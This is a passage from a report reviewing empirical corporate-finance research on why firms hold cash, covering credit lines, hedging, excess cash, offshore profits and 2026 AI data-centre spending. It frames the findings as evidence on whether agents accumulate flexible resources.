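| Unconstrained, low hedging needs | down 10 to up 2 cents | down 16 to 55 cents |

Constrained firms saved cash when their hedging needs were high and repaid debt when those needs were low. For the firms with low needs, the change in cash was never statistically distinguishable from zero. Constrained firms with high needs also took on more debt. Borrowing more after a good year would be odd if cash and debt repayment were interchangeable, but it makes sense if the firm wants money for bad years.

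The results for unconstrained firms fit the theory less neatly. The timing of these firms' opportunities should not affect how much they save, yet under two of the four methods, those with high hedging needs saved significantly more than those with low needs. The difference disappears when hedging needs are based on sales growth. Constrained firms with high needs also held no more cash than those with low needs; among small firms, for example, the averages were 17% and 18% of assets. Acharya and colleagues argue that a firm's cash at any moment reflects past luck as well as policy, so what it does with an extra dollar is a better test. A firm that saves for bad years and spends the money when they come may well have an ordinary average balance.

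In *Precautionary motives for private firms' cash holdings*, Potì, Pattitoni and Petracci (2020) studied 34,646 private European firms and did find higher cash ratios where cash flow and investment needs were less correlated. Their data did not support some other implications of the hedging motive. They also measured investment needs by actual capital spending, the kind of measure that Acharya and colleagues had avoided.

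### Credit lines and the risk of losing them

A firm with a credit line pays the bank a yearly fee on the part it hasn't used. Suppose a bank offers the firm in the illustration a line of 40 for a fee of 0.5% and charges a fair interest rate on whatever the firm borrows. As before, the project is available whatever the firm's income. The line costs 0.2, while keeping 40 in cash costs 0.8.

The danger is that the bank will withdraw the line in the bad year. Call the chance of this q. The firm would then have to raise 40 elsewhere, at a cost of 10. Since a bad year has a 50% chance, the expected cost is 0.5 × q × 10, or 5q. The line is cheaper than cash if:

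0.2 + 5q < 0.8, which means q < 0.12

Cash is better than a credit line if the bank would withdraw the line in more than 12% of bad years, even though cash costs four times as much to hold.

Real credit lines carry this risk. In *Bank Lines of Credit in Corporate Finance*, Sufi (2006) found that almost 85% of the listed American firms in his sample had obtained a line at some point between 1996 and 2003. The median fee was 0.25%, and the median interest rate was 1.5 percentage points above LIBOR, then the benchmark for lending between banks. On those terms, the firm in the illustration should choose cash once the risk of losing the line passes about 8.5%, if it counts the whole 1.5 points as a cost.

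Banks usually attach conditions called covenants to credit lines, and many of these require the borrower to maintain a certain cash flow. Sufi found that when a firm broke a covenant, the credit available to it fell by 15% to 25%. If the firm in the illustration broke a covenant in every bad year, it would lose more than 12% of its line on average, so cash would be better than a line of 40. If it broke one in only a third of bad years, the average loss would be 5% to 8%, and the line would be better on the original terms.

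Credit lines are therefore least dependable for the firms that most need protection from low income. Sufi found that firms with high cash flow relied on credit lines, while firms with low cash flow relied on cash. Only firms without access to a line saved part of their cash flow, even among small firms and firms without credit ratings. This is good evidence that firms treat a credit line as a replacement for a cash reserve, but it isn't conclusive. Sufi counted a firm as having access only if its cash flow was also above the median, so the comparison is partly between more and less profitable firms.

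A bank can promise credit to many firms because they rarely all need it at once. Acharya, Almeida and Campello, in *Aggregate Risk and the Choice Between Cash and Lines of Credit*, argue that credit lines are therefore expensive for a firm whose bad years coincide with other firms' bad years. They found that firms more exposed to economy-wide risk held more cash relative to credit lines.

In *What drives corporate liquidity?*, Servaes, Lins and Tufano (2010) surveyed finance chiefs in 29 countries, who similarly reported keeping spare cash to protect against low income in bad times and credit lines to pay for opportunities in good times. This fits the model of cash and debt, since a credit line with covenants is a form of borrowing capacity and is most dependable when the firm is doing well. Credit lines amounted to about 15% of assets, while cash not needed for day-to-day operations amounted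 to only about 2%.

### Derivatives as a way to need less cash

Derivatives can replace cash directly, as they would for Omega Drug, and they can also make a credit line more dependable. Suppose the bank will lend to the firm in the illustration only if its income is at least 40. The firm would lose its line in the bad year, when its income is 20. If it used derivatives to remove half of its risk without changing its average income, it would earn either 80 or 40. It would then keep the line in the bad year and need to borrow only 20. If it could remove all of the risk, its income would always be 60, which is the cost of the project, and it would need neither cash nor a line.

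In *Cash Flow Hedging and Liquidity Choices*, Disatnik, Duchin and Schmidt (2014) tested this using a 2001 American accounting rule that made firms separate derivatives that stabilise their cash flow from derivatives that protect the value of their assets and debts. Firms that did more cash flow hedging held less cash and had larger credit lines. A one-standard-deviation increase in such hedging was associated with a rise of about 10% in the share of a firm's liquidity that came from credit lines. When Disatnik and colleagues combined all derivatives, they found no relation to cash, as Opler and colleagues had found earlier.

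More recent evidence from Europe fits less well with the idea that firms substitute derivatives for cash. Hommel and Piquard (2025) examined individual currency contracts and found that firms with plenty of cash did not hedge less than others. If derivatives and cash were close substitutes, those firms should have hedged less. One difference is that the study covered only currency risk, which a firm might hedge while keeping cash for risks that no contract covers, such as the failure of a new product.

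### Firms that need every unit now

Rampini and Viswanathan (2010), in *Collateral, Risk Management, and the Distribution of Debt Capacity*, conclude that the firms with the worst access to outside money may prepare least for bad years, contrary to what the discussion so far has suggested. In their model, a firm has to back every promise to pay with collateral, meaning assets that the other side can take if the firm doesn't pay. This applies to hedging contracts as well as loans, because a contract that pays the firm in bad years obliges it to pay in good ones. Collateral that supports a hedge can't also support a loan for new machinery. A poor but productive firm would gain a lot from that machinery today, so it may borrow all it can and leave itself unhedged. If its income then falls, it may have to pass up good investments and shrink.

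The same reasoning applies to cash. Suppose the firm with 100 to spare also has a project this year that costs 100 and returns 133 the year after next. If the firm sets aside 40 for next year, it must raise 40 from outsiders now, which costs 10 for certain. The reserve would save it 10 next year, but only if income is low, so the expected saving is 5. The firm is better off spending everything this year, although it is just as exposed to a bad year as before.

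Airlines seem to behave like this with fuel. Rampini, Sufi and Viswanathan (2012), in *Dynamic Risk Management*, found that more constrained airlines hedged less of their fuel costs, and that individual airlines hedged less when they were more constrained. The comparison within airlines rules out the explanation that some airlines are simply run by more cautious people. But Hommel and Piquard found that European firms rarely post collateral for their currency contracts, so a shortage of collateral can't be the whole reason firms hedge less than they could.

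These results don't necessarily conflict with the finding that constrained firms save. In the model by Acharya and colleagues, the firm has no use for money today. They say their predictions still hold when it does, but their data exclude many of the firms that would need money most. They dropped firms with less than $500,000 in cash, firms with a market value below $10 million, and observations where debt exceeded total assets. Plausibly, firms save when outside money is expensive and they can already fund their best current projects, while poorer firms spend what they have.

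### Access without ownership

*Credit Lines* (Ippolito and Perez, 2012) found that the average unused credit of listed American firms was of the same order of magnitude as their cash, and found support for the idea that firms target the total of the two. A firm with such a target can hold less cash when its credit line grows, which it would not want to do if it valued cash for its own sake.

Firms also substitute cash for credit lines when they stop trusting banks to keep those lines open. Campello, Graham and Harvey (2009), in *The Real Effects of Financial Constraints*, surveyed 1,050 chief financial officers during the 2008 crisis. Constrained firms drew more heavily on their credit lines because they feared that banks would restrict access later.

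We can infer that firms value assured access to money when they would otherwise run short, so the claim that agents accumulate resources needs restating to fit them. Holding cash is one way to secure that access, and the best way when no one else's promise of money is reliable enough. A firm with little cash and a dependable credit line may therefore be pursuing the same instrumental goal as a firm with a large deposit.

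## Which firms hold cash, and what happens when credit dries up

If the models are right, firms should hold a lot of cash when their income is uncertain and outside money is expensive, and little when they can borrow easily. Opler and colleagues tested this on 87,117 yearly observations of listed American firms. They left out financial firms, because they hold securities as part of their business, and utilities, because regulators may supervise their cash holdings. The median firm held cash worth 6.5% of its other assets. The average was higher, at 17%, because some firms held a great deal. It was 51% among the quarter of firms with the most cash and 1.3% among the quarter with the least.

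### Who holds more and who holds less

Opler and colleagues ran a separate regression for each of the 24 years and averaged the results. Each regression estimates how much cash differs between firms that differ in one characteristic but are alike in the others. The regressions use the logarithm of the ratio of cash to other assets, so the coefficients convert into percentage differences. In the table, "25% less" means that a firm holds 7.5 in cash for every 10 held by an otherwise similar firm.

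| Difference between two otherwise similar firms | Cash relative to other assets |
|---|---|
| Investment-grade bond rating | 41% less |
| Debt higher by 10% of total assets | 25% less |
| 100 times the assets | 18% less |
| Pays a dividend | 10% less |
| Industry with fairly volatile cash flow (75th percentile, not 25th) | 5% more |
| Research spending higher by 10% of sales | 14% more |
| Ratio of market value to book value higher by 1 | 16% more |

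The figure for bond ratings comes from a separate regression on 2,400 firms in 1994 and is the most useful one for telling the theories apart. Firms with good ratings held much less cash, as the cost-based account predicts for firms that can borrow cheaply. If cash simply piled up when a firm did well, these firms should have held more, because they have usually done well. Among 216 firms in the S&P 500 index, the rating made no clear difference, possibly because such large firms are too alike in this respect.

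The evidence on risk is weaker. Moving from a calm industry to a fairly volatile one adds only 5% to a firm's cash. Opler and colleagues also compared each firm with its own past instead of with other firms, and found that firms held less cash when their industry was more volatile. Firms whose own cash flow was more volatile did hold more cash in 1994. Debt is also hard to interpret, because firms choose their debt and their cash together. The other conclusions held when Opler and colleagues dropped debt, dividends and capital spending from the regression. All the characteristics together explain only about 22% of the variation in the logarithm of cash.

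The effect of size on cash holdings depends on how large a firm already is. Kakhbod, Reppen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the level of cash always increase with firm size?*, studied 11.2 million European firms, most of them far smaller than any listed company, and found a U-shape in which very small firms hold proportionally more cash and run it down as they grow, while large firms build it up again. Their explanation is that a small firm has good opportunities, little income and expensive outside finance, so it saves cash to pay for growth. As it grows, its opportunities become less pressing and its income covers more of them, so it doesn't fully replace the cash it spends. A large firm faces bigger swings in income and needs a buffer against them. An agent that gathered cash whenever it could would have no reason to let its reserve shrink as its income improved.

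Private firms may also save because their owners are cautious about risk. Potì and colleagues note that the controlling owner of a private firm often has much of their wealth tied up in it. They found higher cash ratios among groups of firms whose returns were negatively skewed, meaning that very bad results were more common than very good ones. A cautious owner would hold more cash in these conditions even if the firm could borrow on reasonable terms.

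### Moving back towards a target

A firm with a target level of cash should rebuild its reserve after a fall and reduce it after a rise. Opler and colleagues looked for this pattern in 10,441 firms with at least five years of data. For the median firm, a 10-percentage-point rise in the cash ratio one year was followed by a fall of about 2.4 points the next. This is weak evidence of a target, because the same thing would happen if firms with no target kept their profits as cash and good years tended to precede bad ones.

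Opler and colleagues therefore estimated a target for each firm and compared the two explanations, using 1,048 firms with complete records from 1971 to 1994. They estimated the target in three ways: from the firm's average cash over the previous five years, from its size and its industry's volatility, and from the full regression. Firms closed between 21% and 33% of the gap between their actual cash and their target each year. At 26% a year, the estimate from the full regression, a firm would close half the gap in a little over two years.

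Cash also fell by about 22 cents for every dollar by which a firm's dividends, investment and debt repayments exceeded its operating income. The target explained 14% of the variation in cash changes, and this shortfall explained 13%. Together they explained 27%, about the sum of the two, so they seem to account for different movements in cash. Firms manage their reserves, but they also let a good deal of their cash rise and fall with profits. All 1,048 firms survived for 24 years, so they may have managed cash better than most.

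### What firms do with an extra dollar

A firm's use of an extra dollar of income is a better guide to its intentions than its cash balance, which also reflects past luck. In a 2004 paper, Heitor Almeida, Murillo Campello and Michael Weisbach argued that a financially constrained firm should save part of that dollar for investments it could not otherwise fund, while an unconstrained firm has no reason to. They tested this on American manufacturers from 1971 to 2000, sorting firms in the same four ways that Acharya and colleagues later used in their study of hedging needs.

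*The Cash Flow Sensitivity of Cash* (Almeida, Campello and Weisbach, 2021), a replication, extended the data to 2019 and tried other methods. The table shows roughly how many cents firms saved from each extra dollar of cash flow. The ranges cover four ways of sorting firms in the original paper and six in the later tests.

| Test | Constrained firms | Unconstrained firms |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimates, 1971–2000 | 5.1 to 6.2 | −0.7 to 1.8 |
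| Extended to 2019 | 2.6 to 7.1 | −2.9 to 1.5 |
| Changes in saving against changes in cash flow | 13.7 to 23.8 | 4.8 to 9.9 |
| Correcting for error in Tobin's q | 4.2 to 10.7 | −0.8 to 6.0 |

Constrained firms saved more than unconstrained firms in every comparison, although the gap was too small to be conclusive in the extended data when Almeida and colleagues sorted firms by payouts. They suspect that low payouts are no longer a good sign of financial trouble, now that firms buy back so many of their shares. The claim that unconstrained firms save nothing is less secure. The original estimates for unconstrained firms were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but these firms also saved in the third test, which follows a criticism by the economist Ivo Welch.

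The timing of the saving also fits the precautionary motive. *Corporate Demand for Liquidity*, an earlier version of Almeida, Campello and Weisbach's 2004 paper, found that constrained firms saved a larger fraction of their cash inflows during recessions.

Riddick and Whited challenged the finding. They ran the same kind of regression on firms in the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, and at first they also found that firms saved out of extra income. After they corrected for errors in measuring Tobin's q, the estimates turned negative in all six countries and were statistically significant by a strict standard in three. Among firms with equally good opportunities, those with more income saved less, as Riddick and Whited's model predicts.

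The sign can flip because income and opportunities tend to rise together. The regression is supposed to compare firms with equally good opportunities, and it uses q to measure them. In Riddick and Whited's data, a firm saves about 15 cents of an extra dollar of cash flow if we ignore q. But an extra dollar of cash flow per dollar of assets goes with a q about 2 points higher, and firms with a higher q save more. We have to subtract this part to find the effect of cash flow alone:

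effect of cash flow = 0.15 − (effect of q × 2)

When q is measured the usual way, its estimated effect on saving is about 0.02, which leaves 0.11. But this q measures a firm's true opportunities very poorly, and random measurement error makes its effect look smaller than it is. Riddick and Whited correct for the error and find an effect of about 0.2, which gives −0.25. So the dispute about the sign depends entirely on how badly q is measured.

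Their correction has weaknesses. It relies on the lopsided distribution of q across firms, it needs a lot of data, and in Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom the data often failed a test of whether the method could give a reliable answer. But Riddick and Whited got a similar result for American firms, −0.31, when they measured q from analysts' profit forecasts instead, though they had forecasts for less than half of the sample. Almeida and colleagues corrected for the same error with past values of q and still found positive saving by constrained firms, as the last row of the table shows. These two reasonable corrections give opposite signs, so we can't tell from these studies whether a typical firm adds to its cash in a good year once we account for its opportunities.

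The two sides disagree about signs, but both found higher figures for small and unrated firms than for large and rated ones. In Riddick and Whited's results, higher meant less negative. They attribute the gap mainly to risk. The unpredictable part of income was twice as large for small firms as for large ones, and in their model a firm with erratic income changes its cash less in response to one year's result. If they are right, we can't use a firm's saving out of income to measure how costly its outside finance is. Vadilyev (2020) gives another reason to doubt this measure in *Firms from Financially Developed Economies Do Not Save Less*. Firms in countries with well-developed financial systems do not save systematically less of their cash flow, although outside money should be easier to get there.

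Neither side's results look like indiscriminate saving, in which firms would keep a large share of each extra dollar however easily they could borrow. Nanda and Vadilyev (2024) found that firms also systematically draw down cash when their cash flow is negative, and the finding holds with and without a correction for error in q. They interpret this as a sensible way to get through a bad period while keeping assets that may become productive again.

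### When lenders pull back

None of this shows that cash helps a firm. Even if firms with more cash invest more, good management or a growing market could explain both the cash and the investment. To test whether cash helps, we need a change in the supply of credit that is unrelated to the firms.

The financial crisis that began in August 2007 came close to this. It started with defaults on home loans, and banks that had lost money on them became less willing to lend to anyone. Duchin, Ozbas and Sensoy (2009), in *Costly External Finance, Corporate Investment, and the Subprime Mortgage Credit Crisis*, compared each firm's investment in the year before July 2007 with its investment in the year after, and checked whether the change depended on how much cash the firm had held a year before the crisis. Comparing a firm with itself removes lasting differences in quality between firms, and a firm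 could not have adjusted its 2006 cash balance in response to a crisis that had not happened yet.

Investment normally averaged about 1.7% of assets per quarter. After the crisis began, it fell by 0.18 percentage points at a firm with no cash. The fall was 0.12 points smaller at a firm at the 75th percentile of cash than at one at the 25th, a difference equal to about two-thirds of the fall at a firm with no cash. Duchin and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because a firm's cash in 2006 is only a rough guide to what it had when the crisis came. Firms with a lot of short-term debt, which they would soon have to refinance, cut investment more, but firms with a lot of long-term debt did not. Cash mattered more in industries that usually depend on outside money.

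The main worry is that cash-rich firms might have been in markets that the crisis hit less hard. Duchin and colleagues tested this using imaginary crises starting in the summers of 2003 to 2006, and the aftermath of the September 11, 2001 attacks, which hurt customers' demand more than the supply of credit. Cash gave no similar protection in any of these periods. The main results also held when cash was measured as much as four years before the crisis. Firms chose their own cash levels, so this isn't as good as an experiment, but it is much stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of firms at a single moment.

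Cash also seems to have helped firms make worthwhile investments. By the end of 2007, shares of the 20% of firms with the most cash had outperformed those of the 20% with the least by about 15 percentage points.

Investment kept falling between July 2008 and March 2009, but Duchin and colleagues no longer found a clear benefit from having held cash. Many firms may not have wanted to invest by then, so cash would have made little difference. Firms had also used up part of their reserves, with average cash falling from 19.0% of assets in mid-2006 to 15.8% in mid-2008.

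As the coronavirus pandemic spread in March 2020, many large companies drew on their bank credit lines at the same time and kept much of the money as cash. Financially constrained firms had also drawn on their credit lines in 2008. It is harder to tell from the 2020 episode whether cash helps, because the pandemic closed shops and factories as well as frightening lenders, which makes the effects of scarce credit difficult to separate from those of lost sales.

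We can infer from the 2007 results that stored cash is useful to firms only when outside money becomes scarce and there is still something worth buying. Naiki and Ogane (2026), in *An empirical test of the precautionary motive*, found that the same two conditions help explain why firms save. They matched 2,301 Japanese firms with their banks and tested whether firms hold cash to avoid missing investment opportunities in general, or only those they would miss if a future shock left them short of money. The data supported the second reason. Firms did hold cash for future investment, but the tendency was stronger among those with good opportunities and a future shortage of money.

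### Cash that the models do not predict

Economists use the term "excess cash" for cash above the level a regression predicts. Opler and colleagues estimate that Chrysler had $5.1 billion in 1994, of which more than $3.9 billion was excess, so their model predicted about $1.2 billion for a firm like Chrysler. The $7.5 billion limit that Chrysler accepted little more than a year later was about six times that amount. The model describes what similar firms hold on average, which can be very different from what a firm's owners will tolerate.

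Firms that acquire a lot of excess cash often keep it. Of those that entered the top quarter for the first time, 55.5% were still there a year later and 38.8% after five years. Among firms with some excess cash, the average excess was 1.2% of other assets in the lowest quarter and 58% in the highest, but firms in the highest quarter had annual capital spending only about 1.4 percentage points higher. Their spending on acquisitions and payments to shareholders was also only slightly higher. When firms fell from the top quarter to the bottom in a single year, the main change was that their operating losses grew from 6.4% to 10.2% of other assets. Their spending on buildings and equipment was more than 14% of other assets, but it had barely changed from the year before.

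The best evidence that firms prefer to accumulate cash is a difference between those above and below their estimated cash targets. When income fell short of spending by a dollar, firms below target let their cash fall by only 12 to 17 cents, while firms above target let it fall by 24 to 36 cents. The same estimates apply in reverse to a surplus, so firms that already had more than enough cash saved more of each extra dollar than firms below target did. Opler and colleagues concluded that managers accumulate excess cash when they can, apparently because they are too cautious. The researchers could not show that conflicts between managers and owners were the reason.

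Some of this cash may only look excessive. Duchin and colleagues used several definitions of excess cash, including Opler and colleagues', and found that firms with more of it before the 2007 crisis maintained their investment better once the crisis began. A regression based on ordinary years can't show how much a firm should keep for a crisis that comes once in several decades. Some large balances may still be unjustified, since a reserve that helps in a crisis can cost more to hold in the years before it than it is worth.

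On balance, the evidence fits firms saving cash for a reason better than firms accumulating as much as they can. Firms that could borrow cheaply held much less cash, small firms ran their reserves down as they grew, and firms with losses spent what they had saved. For instrumental convergence, this suggests that firms do pursue flexible resources, but how much they hold depends on how likely they are to need them and how hard they would be to get later. However, firms seem better at avoiding a shortage than at getting rid of a surplus.

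## The rise in corporate cash since 1980 and its later reversal

Between 1980 and the mid-2000s, the share of assets that the average listed American firm held in cash more than doubled. Firms may have started to accumulate a flexible resource without limit, or their reasons for holding cash may only have grown stronger. To distinguish between these explanations, we need to know which firms held the cash, and the answer depends on how we take the average.

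### Two kinds of average

A simple average counts every firm equally, while an asset-weighted average counts each firm in proportion to its assets. The asset-weighted average is the same as all firms' cash divided by all firms' assets. If a manufacturer has $9 billion of assets with 5% in cash, and a young drug company has $100 million with 60% in cash, their simple average is 32.5% and their asset-weighted average is 5.6%.

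Graham and Leary (2018), in *The Evolution of Corporate Cash*, calculated both averages for listed American firms from 1920 to 2014, excluding financial and regulated firms. The averages moved together for sixty years and then diverged.

| Period | Simple average | Asset-weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 1920s to mid-1940s | Rose steeply | Rose steeply |
| Mid-1940s to 1970 | Fell gradually | Fell gradually |
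| 1980 to 2000 | Rose steeply | Flat |
| 2000 to 2010 | Levelled off | Rose |

The modern level of corporate cash isn't unusual. The simple average also reached about 25% of assets in the 1940s, although part of that was government war bonds. Graham and Leary link the 1940s level to precautionary saving before and during the war. The asset-weighted average in 2014 was about the same as in the 1920s.

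After 1980, the simple average cash ratio rose because young companies, many in technology and health care, listed on Nasdaq with very large cash balances. When Graham and Leary compared each firm with its own past, they found that cash ratios fell between 1981 and 2000, and much of that fall came in firms' first four years after listing. New listings can raise the average even while every firm's ratio falls. Suppose ten firms each hold 10% of their assets in cash and an eleventh joins with 60%. If the ten then drop to 9% and the newcomer to 40%, the average is 11.8%, up from 10% before the newcomer joined.

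The typical firm was running its cash down, which suggests that the rise in the simple average is poor evidence that firms accumulate more cash over time. The newcomers' balances are better evidence of deliberate saving. They were especially large when the firms' profits, sales and access to debt were low, so they can't simply have been accumulated profits. Some young firms raise money from investors well before they need it, as the models predict for a firm that can sell shares now but may not be able to later.

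### Riskier income, smaller inventories and more research

In a 2009 paper, Thomas Bates, Kathleen Kahle and René Stulz found that the simple average rose from 10.5% in 1980 to 23.2% in 2006. They estimated how cash varied with firms' characteristics, then used the estimates to work out how much of the rise came from changes in those characteristics. They attributed it mainly to three changes:

- **Riskier income.** Firms' cash flow became more volatile, which made a shortage more likely.
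- **Fewer inventories and unpaid customer bills.** A firm that is short of money can sell goods without replacing them, or collect what its customers owe. With less of either, it needs more cash.
- **More research.** The St. Louis Fed's *Financing R&D Spending* (2026) notes that research is hard to pay for with outside money because it is intangible, risky and difficult for outsiders to judge.

Bates and colleagues also tested whether managers had built up the cash for their own benefit. If so, cash should have risen most at firms whose managers were well protected from shareholders. They found no consistent evidence of this using an index of such protection and other measures. Economists still disagree. In a 2014 paper, Boris Nikolov and Toni Whited attributed the rise to managers owning too few of their firms' shares.

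Boileau and Moyen (2009), in *Corporate Cash Savings*, asked how riskier income leads firms to hold more cash. In their model, a firm knows its revenue but not its expenses when it decides at the start of the year how much to invest, borrow and pay out. It can't reverse these decisions, so it must hold enough cash to cover the worst expenses that could arise. If expenses could be 20 higher than expected, and tax relief covers 35% of them, the firm needs a reserve of 13. If the uncertainty doubles, it needs 26. The firm may also save against low revenue in later years. Boileau and Moyen call only this second kind of saving "precaution", but this report counts both as precautionary. The paper compared 1971–1982 with 1995–2006 and concluded that the need to cover the current year's expenses explained most of the increase in cash, while saving for later years had become almost irrelevant. Chen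 and colleagues similarly found that firms save mainly because of shocks that arrive after they have committed their money.

Graham and Leary disagree with Bates and colleagues about what changed. Individual firms were not increasing their cash ratios, so changes within them can't have caused the rise. Much of Bates and colleagues' account could still be right, because the firms that listed after 1980 had riskier income and spent more on research. But even after Graham and Leary allowed for such characteristics, firms listed outside the New York Stock Exchange held more cash than firms listed on it.

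Firm characteristics explain much less about the asset-weighted average. Its year-to-year changes mostly followed profits and investment spending. Firms therefore seem to keep only loosely to their targets, as Opler and colleagues also found.

### Whether cash became cheaper to hold

The cost of holding cash should strongly affect how much a firm keeps. In the model by Bolton and colleagues, a firm with no holding cost never pays out any cash. Some economists have therefore argued that corporate cash rose because holding it became less costly. When interest rates are low, for example, a firm loses little by leaving money in an account that pays no interest.

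Over the whole century, Graham and Leary found a statistical relationship between the cost of holding cash and the amount firms held, but it disappeared when they compared changes in one with changes in the other. The test using changes is more convincing, because two series that drift slowly for decades can easily appear related even if neither affects the other. The cost of holding cash explained very little of the rise and fall in firms' cash holdings.

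This is some evidence against the cost-based version of instrumental convergence, which implies that agents should store more when storage is cheaper. But interest rates usually change along with economic conditions that affect firms' other reasons for saving, so a century of national averages is a weak test.

### Profits that firms left abroad

Until the end of 2017, the United States taxed American companies' foreign profits only when the companies brought them home. Suppose a firm earned $100 in Ireland and paid 12.5% tax there. If it brought the remaining $87.50 home, it would owe about another $22.50, the difference between the Irish rate and the American rate of 35%. If it left the money in its Irish subsidiary, it could put off that tax indefinitely. *The Real and Financial Effects of Internal Liquidity* (Albertus, Glover and Levine, 2025) notes that many firms did so in the hope of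 a future tax holiday or reform.

Fritz Foley and three co-authors showed in 2007 that firms facing lower foreign tax rates held more cash, particularly abroad. Faulkender, Hankins and Petersen (2019), in *Understanding the Rise in Corporate Cash*, tested whether this could explain the rise. They used a confidential government survey that American multinationals must answer by law to separate the firms' domestic cash from their foreign cash. Between 1998 and 2008, multinationals' foreign cash grew to 5.4 times its initial level and their domestic cash to 1.9 times. Foreign cash accounted for 85% of the growth in their total cash.

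Where firms hold cash helps separate the tax motive from the precautionary one. Firms that did more research held more cash at home but not abroad. Lower foreign tax rates were associated with more cash abroad but had no clear relation to cash at home. Faulkender and colleagues estimate that falling tax rates on foreign income explain 79% of the rise in foreign cash relative to assets, and find that precaution explains none of it. This makes sense because a firm can't cheaply use foreign cash to cover a shortage at home.

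Research spending also made it easier to avoid tax. A company can give a patent to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other subsidiaries pay to use it, which moves profit to that country. About 92% of the growth in foreign cash was in firms that did research and made sales between their own subsidiaries. By 2008, multinationals held 28.5% of their foreign cash in Ireland, Bermuda and Luxembourg but made only 5.5% of their foreign sales there. Some of the cash at research-heavy firms was therefore a by-product of tax planning rather than a reserve for future projects.

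But taxes can't explain the whole rise. Bates and colleagues found that cash also increased at purely domestic firms, which had no foreign profits to leave abroad. The simple average had stopped rising by about 2000, and taxes are a much better explanation for the later rise in the asset-weighted average, which depends mainly on large companies. Graham and Leary found a strong link between that later rise and the incentive to keep profits abroad.

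In 2017, Congress removed the extra tax on bringing profits home and imposed a one-time tax on profits already abroad. *U.S. Corporations' Repatriation of Offshore Profits*, a Federal Reserve note (Smolyansky, Suarez and Tabova, 2018), reports that American multinationals had about $1 trillion in cash abroad by then. Companies brought home a little over $300 billion in the first quarter of 2018, according to a summary of the note by the law firm McGuireWoods, *Increase in Buybacks Following Tax Reform*.

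Bloomberg's *Fed Paper Says Repatriated Profits Going Mostly to Shareholders* (2018) reported that 15 companies held about 80% of the offshore cash. Their share buybacks, which return money to shareholders, rose from $23 billion to $55 billion in one quarter, according to The Fiscal Times. Their investment was somewhat higher than a year earlier but did not obviously jump, though one quarter is too short to judge investment.

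This growth in cash therefore seems to be poor evidence that firms seek flexible resources, because these companies accumulated it as a side effect of trying to pay less tax. They fit well with Xu and colleagues' condition for a firm to keep all its cash, which is that its owners gain more by waiting. When waiting stopped being worthwhile, the companies quickly returned some of the money.

### Assets that lenders will not accept

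A factory makes good collateral for a loan, but half-finished software and a research team's skills do not. *Rising Intangible Capital, Shrinking Debt Capacity, and the U.S. Corporate Savings Glut* (Falato, Kadyrzhanova and colleagues, 2022) models firms that use both physical and intangible assets but can borrow only against the physical ones. As firms shift towards intangible assets, they can borrow less and so hold more cash. In the model, this shift accounts for three-quarters of the trend in average cash ratios. Falato and colleagues report that it also accounts for the upward trend among both small and large firms and in the aggregate.

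The shift could even reinforce itself. In *Fragile New Economy* (Li 2025), firms' savings become cheap funding for banks and other financial intermediaries, which bid up asset prices. Higher prices give firms a reason to create more assets, so they save more to pay for them.

Economists at the Kansas City Fed found much weaker evidence for the intangible-asset explanation. Before the pandemic, firms with many intangible assets had cash ratios only about 1 percentage point higher than other firms in the same broad industry, and by the end of 2023 there was no measurable difference. This doesn't refute the model, because comparing firms within an industry leaves out differences between industries, such as software and steel, where intangible assets may matter most. The three-quarters figure comes from a model built around this one mechanism, so it shows that the mechanism could explain that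 much of the rise, but other explanations may account for some of the same increase.

Intangible assets also distort the cash ratio, because accounts leave out most of the intangible assets that a firm creates for itself. Suppose two firms each have $20 million in cash and $80 million in other assets. One owns $80 million of machinery, and the other owns $20 million of machinery and $60 million of software that it wrote. The first has a cash ratio of 20%, but the second appears to have one of 50%, because its software isn't in the accounts. When Graham and Leary divided cash by the market value of firms' assets, the simple average was fairly stable after 1980, apart from two stock market slumps and a modest rise late in the period. Some of the increase in the reported cash ratio may therefore be due to the missing intangible assets.

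### The fall after 2020

The St. Louis Fed's figures are asset-weighted and cover listed American firms outside finance and utilities. The mean cash ratio rose by 9.1 percentage points between 1990 and 2010 and fell by 3.4 points between 2020 and 2024. The fall was steepest among cash-rich firms: the 90th percentile dropped by 14.9 points, while the median dropped by only 1.3. Mean research spending relative to assets was 2.0 points higher in 2024 than in 2013. The St. Louis Fed considers this combination consistent with firms having saved cash partly to pay for innovation.

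That is plausible, but the starting year may make the fall look larger. Companies rushed to build up cash in 2020 because of the pandemic, so some of the later decline was probably a return to normal. We also can't tell from the national averages whether the firms that spent their cash were the ones that increased their research.

The simple average, by contrast, shows no sign of a lasting reversal. It was 22.7% in 2024, close to the 23.2% that Bates and colleagues found for 2006 and slightly above the average of about 21% that Chen and colleagues reported for 2010 to 2021. These studies select their firms differently, so small gaps between their figures mean little. Large companies held proportionally less cash in 2024 than in 2020, but the typical listed firm, which is much smaller, still held a lot.

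### Data centres and Berkshire Hathaway

Large technology companies have since put even more money into equipment. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reported that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta would spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly three times what they spent in 2024. Most of the increase is for data centres that train and run AI systems.

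In the third quarter of 2026, three of the four companies spent more on capital projects than their operations brought in. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, gives free cash flow, as companies define it in their accounts, of minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet and minus $2.1 billion at Meta. AI spending was the main cause, though Alphabet also paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up its stock of AI chips. Microsoft's free cash flow was positive, at $18.6 billion, partly because some outside suppliers delivered computing facilities late.

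A company with negative free cash flow can still be far from running out of money. Meta still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*), which would last almost ten years at the third-quarter rate of outflow. It could also borrow, and was creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening its founder's control. The models suggest that a firm in this position should spend freely, as the firm in Riddick and Whited's model does in its most productive years.

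Berkshire Hathaway, the conglomerate that Warren Buffett ran until January 2026, also added to its cash over the same three months. Its balance rose from $365.5 billion at the end of June to $377.4 billion, even though it spent $9.6 billion on its own shares during the quarter, according to Funk (2026) in *Berkshire Hathaway buys back $9.6 billion of its own stock*, an Associated Press report. But Berkshire is an unusual case. It owns several large insurers, which need liquid assets to pay claims, and it buys whole companies, so it may be waiting for good ones at acceptable prices. Its total balance doesn't show how much of the cash serves either purpose.

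Berkshire and Amazon were both acquiring resources. Amazon expected to spend about $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, and whether it was giving up flexibility by doing so depends on how flexible computing power is.

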